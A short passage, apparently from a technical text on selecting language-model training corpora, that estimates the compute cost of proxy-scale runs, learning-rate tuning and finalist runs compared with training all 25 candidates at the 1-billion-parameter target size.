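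A developer can combine these safeguards with a moderate amount of compute. Suppose the developer has 25 corpora and a target of 1 billion parameters, and every run uses 100 tokens per parameter. Training on all 25 corpora at 150 million parameters takes about 0.6 times the compute of one target run, or 2.8 times with five learning rates for each corpus. Training three finalists at 530 million parameters adds about 0.8. The search, including the tuning, and the final run take about as much compute as 4.7 target runs, compared with 25 for training every candidate once at full size.
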